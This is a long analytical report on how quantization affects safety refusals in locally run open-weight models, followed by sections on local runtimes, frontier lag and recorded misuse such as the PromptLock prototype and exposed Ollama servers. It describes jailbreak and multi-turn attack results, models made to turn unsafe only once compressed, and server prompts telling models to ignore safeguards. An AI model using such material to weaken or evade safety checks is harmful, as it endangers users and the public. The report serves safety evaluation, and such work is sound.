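Kaya cites earlier work showing that whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply, and mainly on a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Suppose a model gives a refusing opening a probability of 51% and a complying one 49%. A small error in the weights can reverse the order, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, the same error would not reverse the order.

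Most rounding errors have nothing to do with refusing, and they largely cancel out across thousands of multiplications. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the refusal direction before and after 4-bit rounding and found that it changed little, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every file (1 would mean an identical direction). But some of those files had stopped refusing much of what the original refused, so preserving the direction does not guarantee that a model will still refuse.

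### Results from 2024 and 2025

In an early test, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights each, including the chat version of Llama 2, and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Compressing the Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits with either GPTQ or AWQ lowered its score by no more than 5 points on any aspect.

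At 3 bits, GPTQ lost about 50 points on toxicity, although its MMLU score fell by only about 8. AWQ's worst loss was about 10 points, on fairness. The GPTQ model responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, while less compressed versions had responded to between 10% and 60%. Hong and colleagues suspect that it had become bad at following instructions in general, including its standing instruction to avoid toxic content.

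These scores measure refusals only indirectly. Under 4-bit GPTQ, the ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 while the model declined far fewer questions in most of the ethics tests. The results also depended on GPTQ's randomly chosen sample text. When Hong and colleagues repeated the process with three different samples, scores on three of the eight aspects varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits, and by as much as 15 at 3 bits. Two people who compress the same model with the same program can therefore get files that behave differently.

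*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals more directly, with 1,067 questions that a model should decline or handle carefully. None of its four quantization methods is a GGUF format. QUIK leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded, while QuIP# and AQLM store weights in groups as preset patterns, much as some i-quants do. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated safe.

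| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 16 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so results from one model would have been misleading about the other. The number of bits was also a poor guide to safety, since 2-bit AQLM was safer than 4-bit QuIP# on Llama. A copy of Llama with its refusals deliberately removed scored 63.3, and even the worst compressed version of Llama lost less than a third as much safety.

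Five linguists also rated answers from four versions of Llama. They judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK version, 13.5% for the 2-bit QuIP# version and 37.0% for the copy without refusals. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit version's answers were gibberish or repetition.

In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 4-bit AWQ compression raised the share of harmful requests that the chat version of Llama 2 7B complied with by about 13 percentage points, from 29.8% to 42.4%, under similar sampling settings. For Gemma 7B, the like-for-like rise was from 9.4% to 17.9%. The most alarming figures, 0.3% for Llama before compression and 42.4% after, are not comparable because Chen and colleagues tested the AWQ version with sampling settings chosen to provoke failures.

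Even the 13-point difference is hard to interpret. The 8-bit version of Llama complied with 39.1% of requests, nearly as many as the 4-bit version, although 8-bit rounding hardly changes a model. Something other than lost precision probably contributed to the difference.

The other three methods in the study train the model further on ten example conversations while compressing it. The 4-bit Llama models complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests when the examples were harmless, and with up to 85% when they were harmful. The extra training may well explain most of this compliance. Some of these rates differ between the paper's text and its table, in one case by more than 12 points. llama.cpp's quantization program does no training, even with an importance matrix, so these results are weak evidence about GGUF files. Chen and colleagues also developed a repair that uses the original model's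 answers to retrain only the weights most important for safety. They report that it brought refusals back to about their former level.

### GGUF files compared with AWQ and GPTQ

Kadadekar's study of June 2026 is more useful to llama.cpp users because it includes GGUF files. It tests whether developers can assume that a compressed model still refuses bad requests if it still writes good answers. Kadadekar compressed six models with between 1 and 7 billion weights in up to eight ways. In nine of the 45 compressed files, refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while a standard measure of answer quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. The table counts these nine as hidden losses, along with a tenth that narrowly missed the quality limit. Its last column gives the largest change in refusals, in either direction, as measured by a judge model.

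| Format | Files tested | Hidden losses | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The GGUF files refused about as often as the originals at quantization levels down to Q4_K_M. Nearly all the changes in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each rate was measured on 220 prompts. A 2.7-point difference would then be six prompts, which is weak evidence of a real change, but the test could also have missed a real change of a few points.

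The two largest losses look worse than they were. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 and 68 points of refusals, by a count that seems to rely on stock phrases, while their quality scores rose by about 8. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same experiments, attributes the higher scores to degenerate, repetitive output. These files were faulty, and a person reading a few answers would probably have noticed. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are better evidence against the shortcut, because they lost between 12 and 23 points of refusals while their quality scores barely moved.

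At 3 bits and below, GGUF files also began to fail. Llama 3.2 1B lost 13.6 points at Q3_K_S, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 12.3 at Q2_K. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* describes the same pattern, with most models still refusing adequately at Q3_K_S and small ones failing badly at Q2_K.

Jailbreak prompts are a harder test than plain requests. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* found that the 1B Llama model complied with none of one family of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits, 3.3% at Q6_K, 6.7% at Q5_K_M, none at Q4_K_M and 33.3% at Q3_K_S. These rates are all multiples of about 3.3%, so the test probably used only 30 prompts. The rises at Q6_K and Q5_K_M would then be only one and two answers, but ten at Q3_K_S is hard to explain by chance.

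The project also tested attacks spread over several messages. Compression made some models more vulnerable to them, most of all the 1B Llama, but Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 139* found no significant evidence that it weakened models more against these attacks than against direct ones. The attacks succeeded so often against Llama 3.1 8B at every level of compression that the level hardly mattered.

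### Random variation and unreliable judges

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) appeared in the same month as Kadadekar's study and reached a much milder conclusion about AWQ. Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models, with about 2,000 responses at each setting. In seven of them, the 4-bit AWQ version complied with harmful prompts no more often than the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals before quantization. Its compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Since both studies used AWQ, the method alone cannot explain Kadadekar's large losses. The choice of models and the way the particular files were made must have mattered too.

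Prasad and Pal found a bigger problem in the sampling temperature, which controls how often a program picks a token other than the most likely one. At the highest temperature they tried, their measure of how often a model's decisions changed reached 53% for the most vulnerable models, even where the average compliance rate changed little. The combined damage from compression and high temperature was roughly the sum of their separate effects, or less.

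Even an uncompressed model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts were refused under some settings and answered under others. A study that asks each question once, at an ordinary temperature, can therefore find many prompts that the original refused and the compressed copy answered, but it would find about as many by comparing two runs of the original.

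Turning off random sampling does not solve this. When the program always picked the most likely token, the same file gave identical text every time, but Kaya's 8-bit copies still got a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, because a tiny error early in a reply can change the rest. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate did not change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in tests of social bias, where up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the total score.

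Single examples are therefore weak evidence. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression systematically degrades safeguards, and illustrates this with a model that refused a request at 16 bits and answered it in full at 4. Such examples can occur even when compression has no overall effect. Prasad and Pal also found that seven of nine models were no less safe after compression, which fits poorly with the claim that the degradation is systematic.

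The judge is another source of error. Programs that search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" need little compute but are crude, and in Kadadekar's study the phrase count and the judge model differed by 65 points on one Q4_K_M file. Compression can make this worse. Kadadekar found that the files that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways, and a phrase count may count an unusual refusal as compliance.

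Judge models assess the whole answer, but they also make mistakes. In a stress test of one model, Kaya's judge found harmful content in 21% of replies, while human labelers found it in 38%. Kaya had cut replies off at 128 tokens, and the judge and the labelers often disagreed about replies in which the model had started to comply before the cutoff. Such errors matter little if they affect the original and compressed models equally, but they distort the measured difference between the two if compression changes the length or style of the answers.

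A broken file can make a model look perfectly safe if a study reports only the share of unsafe answers, or completely unsafe if it reports only the share of safe ones. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection (2026)*, one compressed version of Gemma 7B produced invalid output 99.8% of the time. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero, and its share of safe answers fell from 92.9% to zero. The working 4-bit versions of Gemma in the same test differed from the original by less than a percentage point, within the variation between repeated runs.

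Text alone may also not show why a model complied, because the reply may look the same whether the model failed to recognise a dangerous request or recognised it and answered anyway (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, *Silent Alarm*, 2026). Their method reads the model's internal state just before it starts to write.

### Rounding compared with other errors of the same size

Kaya's November 2026 study was designed with these problems in mind. It uses an 8-bit copy as a baseline for random variation, and Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them. The study tests whether refusals change because of the particular errors rounding introduces, or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

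Kaya made 4-bit copies of three small chat models in the default format of MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Kaya tested them on 562 plain harmful requests, on the same requests in a stress test that makes refusing unusually hard, and on 400 jailbreak prompts of the sort found online. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Model | Plain requests | Stress test | Jailbreak prompts |
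|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.0 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only three of these shifts, the first two for Qwen2.5 and the last for Llama, are large enough to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. On plain requests, Qwen2.5's compliance rose from 1.6% (9 requests) to 4.3% (24 requests). In the stress test, the verdict changed on 101 of 562 prompts, a churn of 18%. Of these, 68 moved towards harm and 33 away from it, a net shift of 35 prompts, or 6.2 points. Human labels gave a larger shift of 19.4 points, but with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

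Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts instead fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

To find the cause, Kaya took the rounding error E, the difference between the rounded weights and the original weights W, and built new models with weights

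$$W + aE$$

Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary 4-bit model. Setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every error but keeps its size, and a = ½ halves every error. Other versions shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
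| The real rounding error (4-bit file) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| The error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shift grows with the error and seems to change direction when the error does, while the shifts caused by random errors average close to zero. If the models were simply fragile, any disturbance would have pushed them the same way. Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the specific rounding error in each file.

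That conclusion holds, but it does not mean that rounding is worse than random noise. The six random versions of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the real file's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. With only six random versions, the Llama result is compatible with a simpler view, in which every disturbance of this size moves refusals a few points up or down and 4-bit rounding is one such disturbance. The real file stands out more clearly for Qwen2.5.

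The usual quality checks, such as perplexity, will not predict how compression changes a model's safety behavior. Applying just half the rounding error to Llama raised its perplexity on ordinary replies by only 0.5%, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. MXFP4, the 4-bit format that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, raised perplexity the most in all three models but left Qwen2.5's stress test result unchanged. It did, however, make Qwen2.5 fail to end its turn in 10.5% of harmless conversations and write the user's next message itself.

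Kaya also used llama.cpp to make Q4_K_M files for the two models that had shifted, and neither shifted significantly. Qwen2.5 changed by −1.2 points and Llama by +2.5, although 16% and 12% of their individual verdicts changed. With Kadadekar's six files, that makes eight tests of Q4_K_M in which the overall refusal rate hardly moved. All the models had 7 billion weights or fewer, and Kaya's files used no importance matrix, unlike many that people download. AWQ reproduced the earlier shift in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama.

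Kaya cites a 2026 study in which Park, Kim and Lee interfered with the chat format (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) in GGUF files. They found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

### Testing the file that people will run

Egashira and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed, including in GGUF formats. If the original model passes a safety test, that doesn't show that a compressed copy from an untrusted source is safe, so the compressed file itself needs testing.

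The test needs more prompts than people might expect. When the shift is small, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{N}}$$

With a churn of 18% and 100 prompts, the standard error of the shift is 4.2 points, so a real shift of 6 points could easily pass for chance. With Kaya's 562 prompts, it is 1.8 points. Also comparing the 16-bit original with an 8-bit copy shows how much churn to expect from a change that should not matter. Someone with enough memory can use the 8-bit file, since none of Kaya's 8-bit files had a statistically significant shift.

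The program's settings matter too, because some programs also compress the KV cache, the stored numbers for earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, and no single number of bits was safe for every model. Compressing the cache doesn't change the weights file, so a tester has to run the model with the settings its users will have.

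## What an ordinary computer can run in 2026

Most people who run a model at home leave such settings to a chat program. In 2023 that might have been GPT4All, and in 2026 it is more likely to be Ollama or LM Studio. These programs have made local models much easier to use, and small models have improved a great deal. But the best open-weight models have become too large for home computers, so most estimates of how far "open models" trail the frontier do not apply to the models a person could run on a laptop.

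### The programs people use

The first llama.cpp ran models only on the main processor. Volunteers later added support for graphics cards, which read their own memory much faster but usually have less of it. If a model is too big for the card, llama.cpp can put some layers there and keep the rest in main memory. The time per token is then roughly

$$t = \frac{S_{\text{card}}}{B_{\text{card}}} + \frac{S_{\text{main}}}{B_{\text{main}}}$$

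where S is the size of the weights in each memory and B is that memory's bandwidth. Suppose 12 GB of a 16 GB model is on a card that reads 500 GB a second, and the other 4 GB is in main memory that reads 67 GB a second. The two parts take 0.024 and 0.060 seconds, which gives about 12 tokens a second. A card with room for the whole model would manage 31, and the processor alone about 4. The quarter of the model in main memory takes up 71% of the time, so it pays to choose a model that fits entirely on the card.

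Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released Ollama in July 2023. It downloads models by name from an online library and runs them with llama.cpp. The podcast network TWiT's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026) demonstrates Ollama with a Qwen 3.5 model of 9 billion weights. One typed command downloads the 6.6 GB model and starts a chat, which works with Wi-Fi turned off. LM Studio, which also uses llama.cpp, does much the same through windows and menus.

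By July 2026 Ollama had nearly 9 million users. GPT4All had 50,000 monthly users in August 2023, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Ollama now offers models on hosted servers, so its users are not necessarily offline. Some users have also left their own Ollama servers open to the internet.

Nomic AI released version 3.10 of GPT4All in February 2025, but the program seems to have become less prominent since then. Hugging Face lists a dozen programs that can run one compressed copy of Kimi K3, and GPT4All is not among them. That is weak evidence about how many people still use GPT4All, but it suggests that the program is no longer an obvious choice.

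Gerganov's team, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. The announced plans, which Willison quotes, include easier installation for casual users and closer links with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most new language models use. Someone still has to write code for each new model design before llama.cpp can run it. Kimi K3, for example, at first needed a modified copy of llama.cpp because its maintainers had not yet accepted the necessary code.

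The move brings the maintainers of llama.cpp, the main program for running local models, into Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing them. This gives Hugging Face more influence over how people run models locally, but the company could not shut llama.cpp down, because the MIT licence lets anyone keep using and developing their own copy.

### Distillation by the developers themselves

The GPT4All developers copied another company's chatbot, but the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own model. In January 2025 it published R1, a large open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers, along with small models it had made by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on R1's output.

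DeepSeek's distillation worked much better than GPT4All's training had. The research group Epoch AI lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47%, and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 62%. DeepSeek started from the version without Alibaba's instruction tuning, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. GPT4All's training, by contrast, had left LLaMA's average score on reasoning tests roughly unchanged.

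In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled a later version of R1 into a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, which scored 61% on these questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ten months older, had scored 26%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had scored 31%. At 4.8 bits per weight, DeepSeek's 8B model is about 5 GB, so a cheap laptop can run a model that beats the 2023 GPT-4 on this test. But a small model has less room for general knowledge and may do worse on other tasks.

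A developer can distil its own model without anyone's permission. It can also use the probabilities the large model assigns to every token, whereas an outside customer may get only the text.

Outsiders are still copying models, however. If the US agencies are right that DeepSeek and others distilled American models, some abilities have passed from a hosted American model to a large Chinese one and then to a small model on someone's laptop. The American provider could have detected only the first step.

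### Qwen 3.8 on a laptop

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026, are at opposite ends of the range. At exactly 4 bits per weight, they would need

$$27 \times 10^9 \times \frac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 13.5\ \text{GB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.8 \times 10^{12} \times \frac{4}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 1{,}400\ \text{GB}$$

The actual files are somewhat larger, at 17 GB for Qwen in the Q4_K_M format and 1,561 GB for a lossless copy of Kimi.

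The Qwen file is too big for a laptop with 16 GB of memory but fits easily on one with 32 GB. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running it in LM Studio on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB and on a small Nvidia desktop machine. His usual test is to ask a model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Qwen's drawing was the best he had got from a local model, but it took 21 minutes. The model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens of drawing code.

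With reasoning turned off, the model finished in 137 seconds and drew a misshapen bicycle. It generated 27 tokens a second. If the program read the whole file of weights for each token, it read about 460 GB a second, compared with 100 GB a second for the M2 chip in the earlier examples. Laptops have become much faster since 2023, but reasoning can take up the time saved. A hosted service can run long reasoning faster because it has faster hardware. Willison recommends starting with low reasoning or none.

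A laptop with less memory than Willison's can also do useful work. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes a coding agent (a program that lets a model edit and run code by itself) working for three hours on a machine with 64 GB of memory.

Small mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 26 billion weights but uses about 4 billion per token. At 4.8 bits per weight, its file is nearly as large as Qwen's, but the program reads about 2.4 GB per token instead of 16 GB. Boykis used it for programming on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory and estimates in *Running local models is good now* (2026), from personal impression rather than measurement, that it reaches about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models.

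Alibaba released a similar model, Qwen4 35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026), which collects users' measurements, already listed it at 167 tokens a second on an M5 Max with 64 GB of memory. That run used speculative decoding, in which the program guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together.

Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, is less enthusiastic in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Ellis bought a workstation graphics card to run local Qwen models, and it paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis still cannot trust the models to work unsupervised, because they get stuck in endless loops and make things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. This is consistent with Kurt's finding that 4-bit files lose little on standard tests, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and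 so has many more chances to go wrong than a model answering a single question.

### Kimi K3 on a data-centre machine

Kimi K3 is too large for any ordinary computer, even though Moonshot trained it to be stored at about 4 bits per weight. A publisher called qtum compressed it much further and tested the results on a server with eight Nvidia H100 cards and 2 TB of main memory. The measurements are on Hugging Face. The table compares qtum's two copies with the lossless copy and with a compressed copy by another publisher, Unsloth.

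| Copy | Size (GB) | Experts per layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1,561 | 896 | 1.35 |
| Unsloth, IQ1_S | 594 | 896 | 1.88 |
| qtum, IQ1_S-XS | 579 | 896 | 1.92 |
| qtum, IQ1_S-XXS-832e | 540 | 832 | 1.96 |

The three small copies store most of their weights in about 1.6 bits each, and their perplexity is 40 to 46% higher. An even smaller format, which keeps only the sign of each weight and a shared scale, reduced the file to 501 GB but raised perplexity to about 500,000, which made the model unusable. That format is meant for models trained to work with weights this coarse.

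qtum made the smallest copy by removing 64 experts from each layer. Kimi uses 16 experts per layer for each token, and some of them far more than others. In one layer, the busiest expert handled 57,948 tokens of a sample text and the least busy handled 52. Removing the experts that contributed least saved 39 GB, and the increase in perplexity was within the margin of error.

That margin was wide because the test used only about 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The English part of the sample used to rank the experts came from the same Wikipedia collection. An expert that contributes little on that sample could still matter for a language or subject the sample barely covers. qtum's only other checks were a few tries at Chinese reasoning and code.

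Even on this server, the 579 GB copy generated only 6.8 tokens a second and processed prompts at 3 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token prompt would take more than five minutes. qtum kept the experts in main memory on the grounds that the cards could not hold either file, but the cards have 640 GB combined, which is more than either file needs. The server could probably run the model faster with more of it on the cards. The smallest copy should also run on a workstation with 512 GB of main memory and a graphics card, which a company or a rich enthusiast could afford.

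### How far behind the frontier

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public scored 368.

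The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the result depends on the date. It was 64 days when the Kimi weights came out in November. An average varies less with the date, and Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture given in October before Ergo came out, includes a timeline of important releases. Chinese companies made all four of the 2026 models on that timeline.

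The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's Epoch AI analysis from 16 October, found that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.

These figures are for the best open-weight models on any hardware. Epoch AI's latest estimate for models that fit on one gaming graphics card is from August 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*. By that estimate, a card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on a general index in December 2024, and a Qwen model with 30 billion weights scored 53 less than eight months later.

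| Models | Tests | Lag (months) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight, any hardware | General index | 3 | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Best open-weight, any hardware | General index, average since January | 4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Best open-weight, any hardware | Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Barry, October 2026 |
| Fits one gaming card | General benchmarks | 6–12 | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The estimate for gaming cards is more than a year old, so the lag may have changed. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen 3.8 27B beat Qwen 3.7-Plus, a closed model that was one of the company's strongest in May 2026. That suggests small models are still improving quickly, but the comparison includes only Alibaba's models.

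Benchmarks probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open models. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions.

Scores also leave out much of what a home user experiences. In a March 2026 post quoted by Willison, Gerganov wrote that a local setup is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". Different people write the chat program, the template that formats the prompt and the code that runs the model, and a mistake in any of them can make a good model perform badly. The lag measured on a carefully configured server is therefore the least that someone running a 4-bit file with default settings can expect.

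Reliability is another problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The estimate uses the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so an open model that has caught up may still fail half its attempts at tasks of that length.

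A lag in months also doesn't measure how capable a model is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per affected release. The model was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and anyone could download it.

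## Recorded misuse of local models and safeguards that need no provider

Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 measured what someone could do with a downloaded model. There is much less evidence of what people have done with one. The public cases mix criminal use with research prototypes and speculation about what criminals might do, and the best-known one turned out to be a prototype.

### The PromptLock malware

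In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, running under Ollama, to write some of its code as it ran. ESET found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen PromptLock used against anyone. Its function for destroying files appeared to be unfinished.

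Academics then contacted ESET, which added an update on 3 September saying that their research prototype closely resembled the samples. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) identified them as researchers at New York University. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), describes a program that used modest open-weight models to carry out every stage of an attack under controlled conditions, from exploring a computer to writing the ransom note. The program could not stay on a machine, spread to others or hide from advanced defences, all of which a criminal would probably want it to do.

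PromptLock is therefore a research prototype with no known victims. ESET still calls it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which fairly describes the software. It is good evidence that such an attack is feasible, but no evidence that criminals were making one.

### Exposed Ollama servers

Ollama normally answers only programs on the same computer. The computer's owner can change one setting to make it answer anyone on the internet, and by default it does not ask for a password. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a survey with another security firm, Censys, that found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

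Far fewer servers were available at any one time. In the survey, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. Home internet addresses also change, so the total may include some machines more than once.

The most common models in the survey had between 8 and 14 billion weights, and 48% of the servers had a model in the Q4_K_M format. In Kaya's and Kadadekar's tests, which used slightly smaller models than these, compression to Q4_K_M hardly changed how often the models refused. At least 201 servers, or about 0.1%, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only some of the instructions.

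SentinelOne warns that criminals could use these servers to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation while the owners pay for the electricity. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* repeated the warning. Both are speculation about what hackers could do.

Other companies have caught people using exposed servers without permission. Pillar Security traced a commercial scheme that systematically searched for unprotected AI servers, including those running Ollama, and found that attempts to exploit a server began within hours after it appeared in internet scans. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy AI servers run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts judged that most of the attackers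 were looking for weaknesses to use later.

Some intruders wanted the models for hacking. Zenity Labs reports that one tried to direct an attack on a real target through an exposed server, but the company's sensors blocked it. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, June 2026) describes someone who spent about 15 hours over two days using an exposed Ollama server to develop an automated hacking tool. The tool targeted only private practice systems. Clark says that the developer's purpose is unclear and the tool might have a legitimate use, but that taking the computing power was illegal either way.

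| Case | Grade | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLock, 2025 | Research prototype | None |
| Commercial scheme using exposed servers | Criminal use | Stolen computing power |
| Attack on a real target through an exposed server | Attempted criminal use | None, because it was blocked |
| Hacking tool developed on an exposed server, June 2026 | Criminal use of the server, purpose unclear | Stolen computing power |
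| Sessions on decoy servers, 2025–26 | Mostly preparation for attacks | None |
| Spam, phishing or disinformation from exposed servers | Speculation | None |

None of these cases shows a victim harmed by text a chat model wrote offline. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi may come closer, since its organisers' reports mentioned locally run models, but OpenAI did not establish whether those models helped the campaign.

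The models on the exposed servers are also unusual among local models, because outsiders can reach them over the internet. Clark's team could read the hacking tool's instructions only because its developer had used someone else's server, which the team could observe.

### Why so few cases prove little

In September 2026 police arrested a man after OpenAI flagged ChatGPT conversations in which he allegedly threatened to kill his former girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). No company would have seen the same words typed into llama.cpp. Misuse of hosted models is recorded partly because providers look for it, and nobody does this for offline models. Comparing recorded cases will therefore make local models look safer than they are.

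A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people commit n crimes with local models, and each has a probability p of coming to light and being traced to such a model. If the cases are independent, the probability that the public record contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If there had been 1,000 crimes and the chance of tracing each was one in a thousand, the probability of tracing none would be 37%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. If the chance of tracing each was one in a hundred, that probability would fall to less than one in 20,000, and an empty record would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 1,000 crimes.

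The chance of tracing a crime to a local model depends on the kind of crime. A phishing email looks much the same whether a person or any particular model wrote it, and police may solve the fraud without asking about the model. PromptLock contained the prompts for its model, so anyone who examined the file could see that it used one. The lack of known attacks with similar malware is therefore somewhat reassuring, but the lack of known phishing emails from local models is almost no evidence that they are rare. Investigators would examine an attack that killed many people intensively, so they would be more likely to discover that a local model was involved.

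Publicity can also inflate the record of misuse. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and the press can report a prototype as malware before anyone learns where it came from. It is therefore important to check individual cases, although checking them won't reveal the ones nobody saw.

### What a seized computer can show

Police who seize a computer may recover much of what its owner asked a local model. Murtuza tested this in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) with Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux. Murtuza copied the disk of a clean virtual machine, installed one of the programs, entered ten scripted prompts, shut the machine down normally and compared the disk with the earlier copy.

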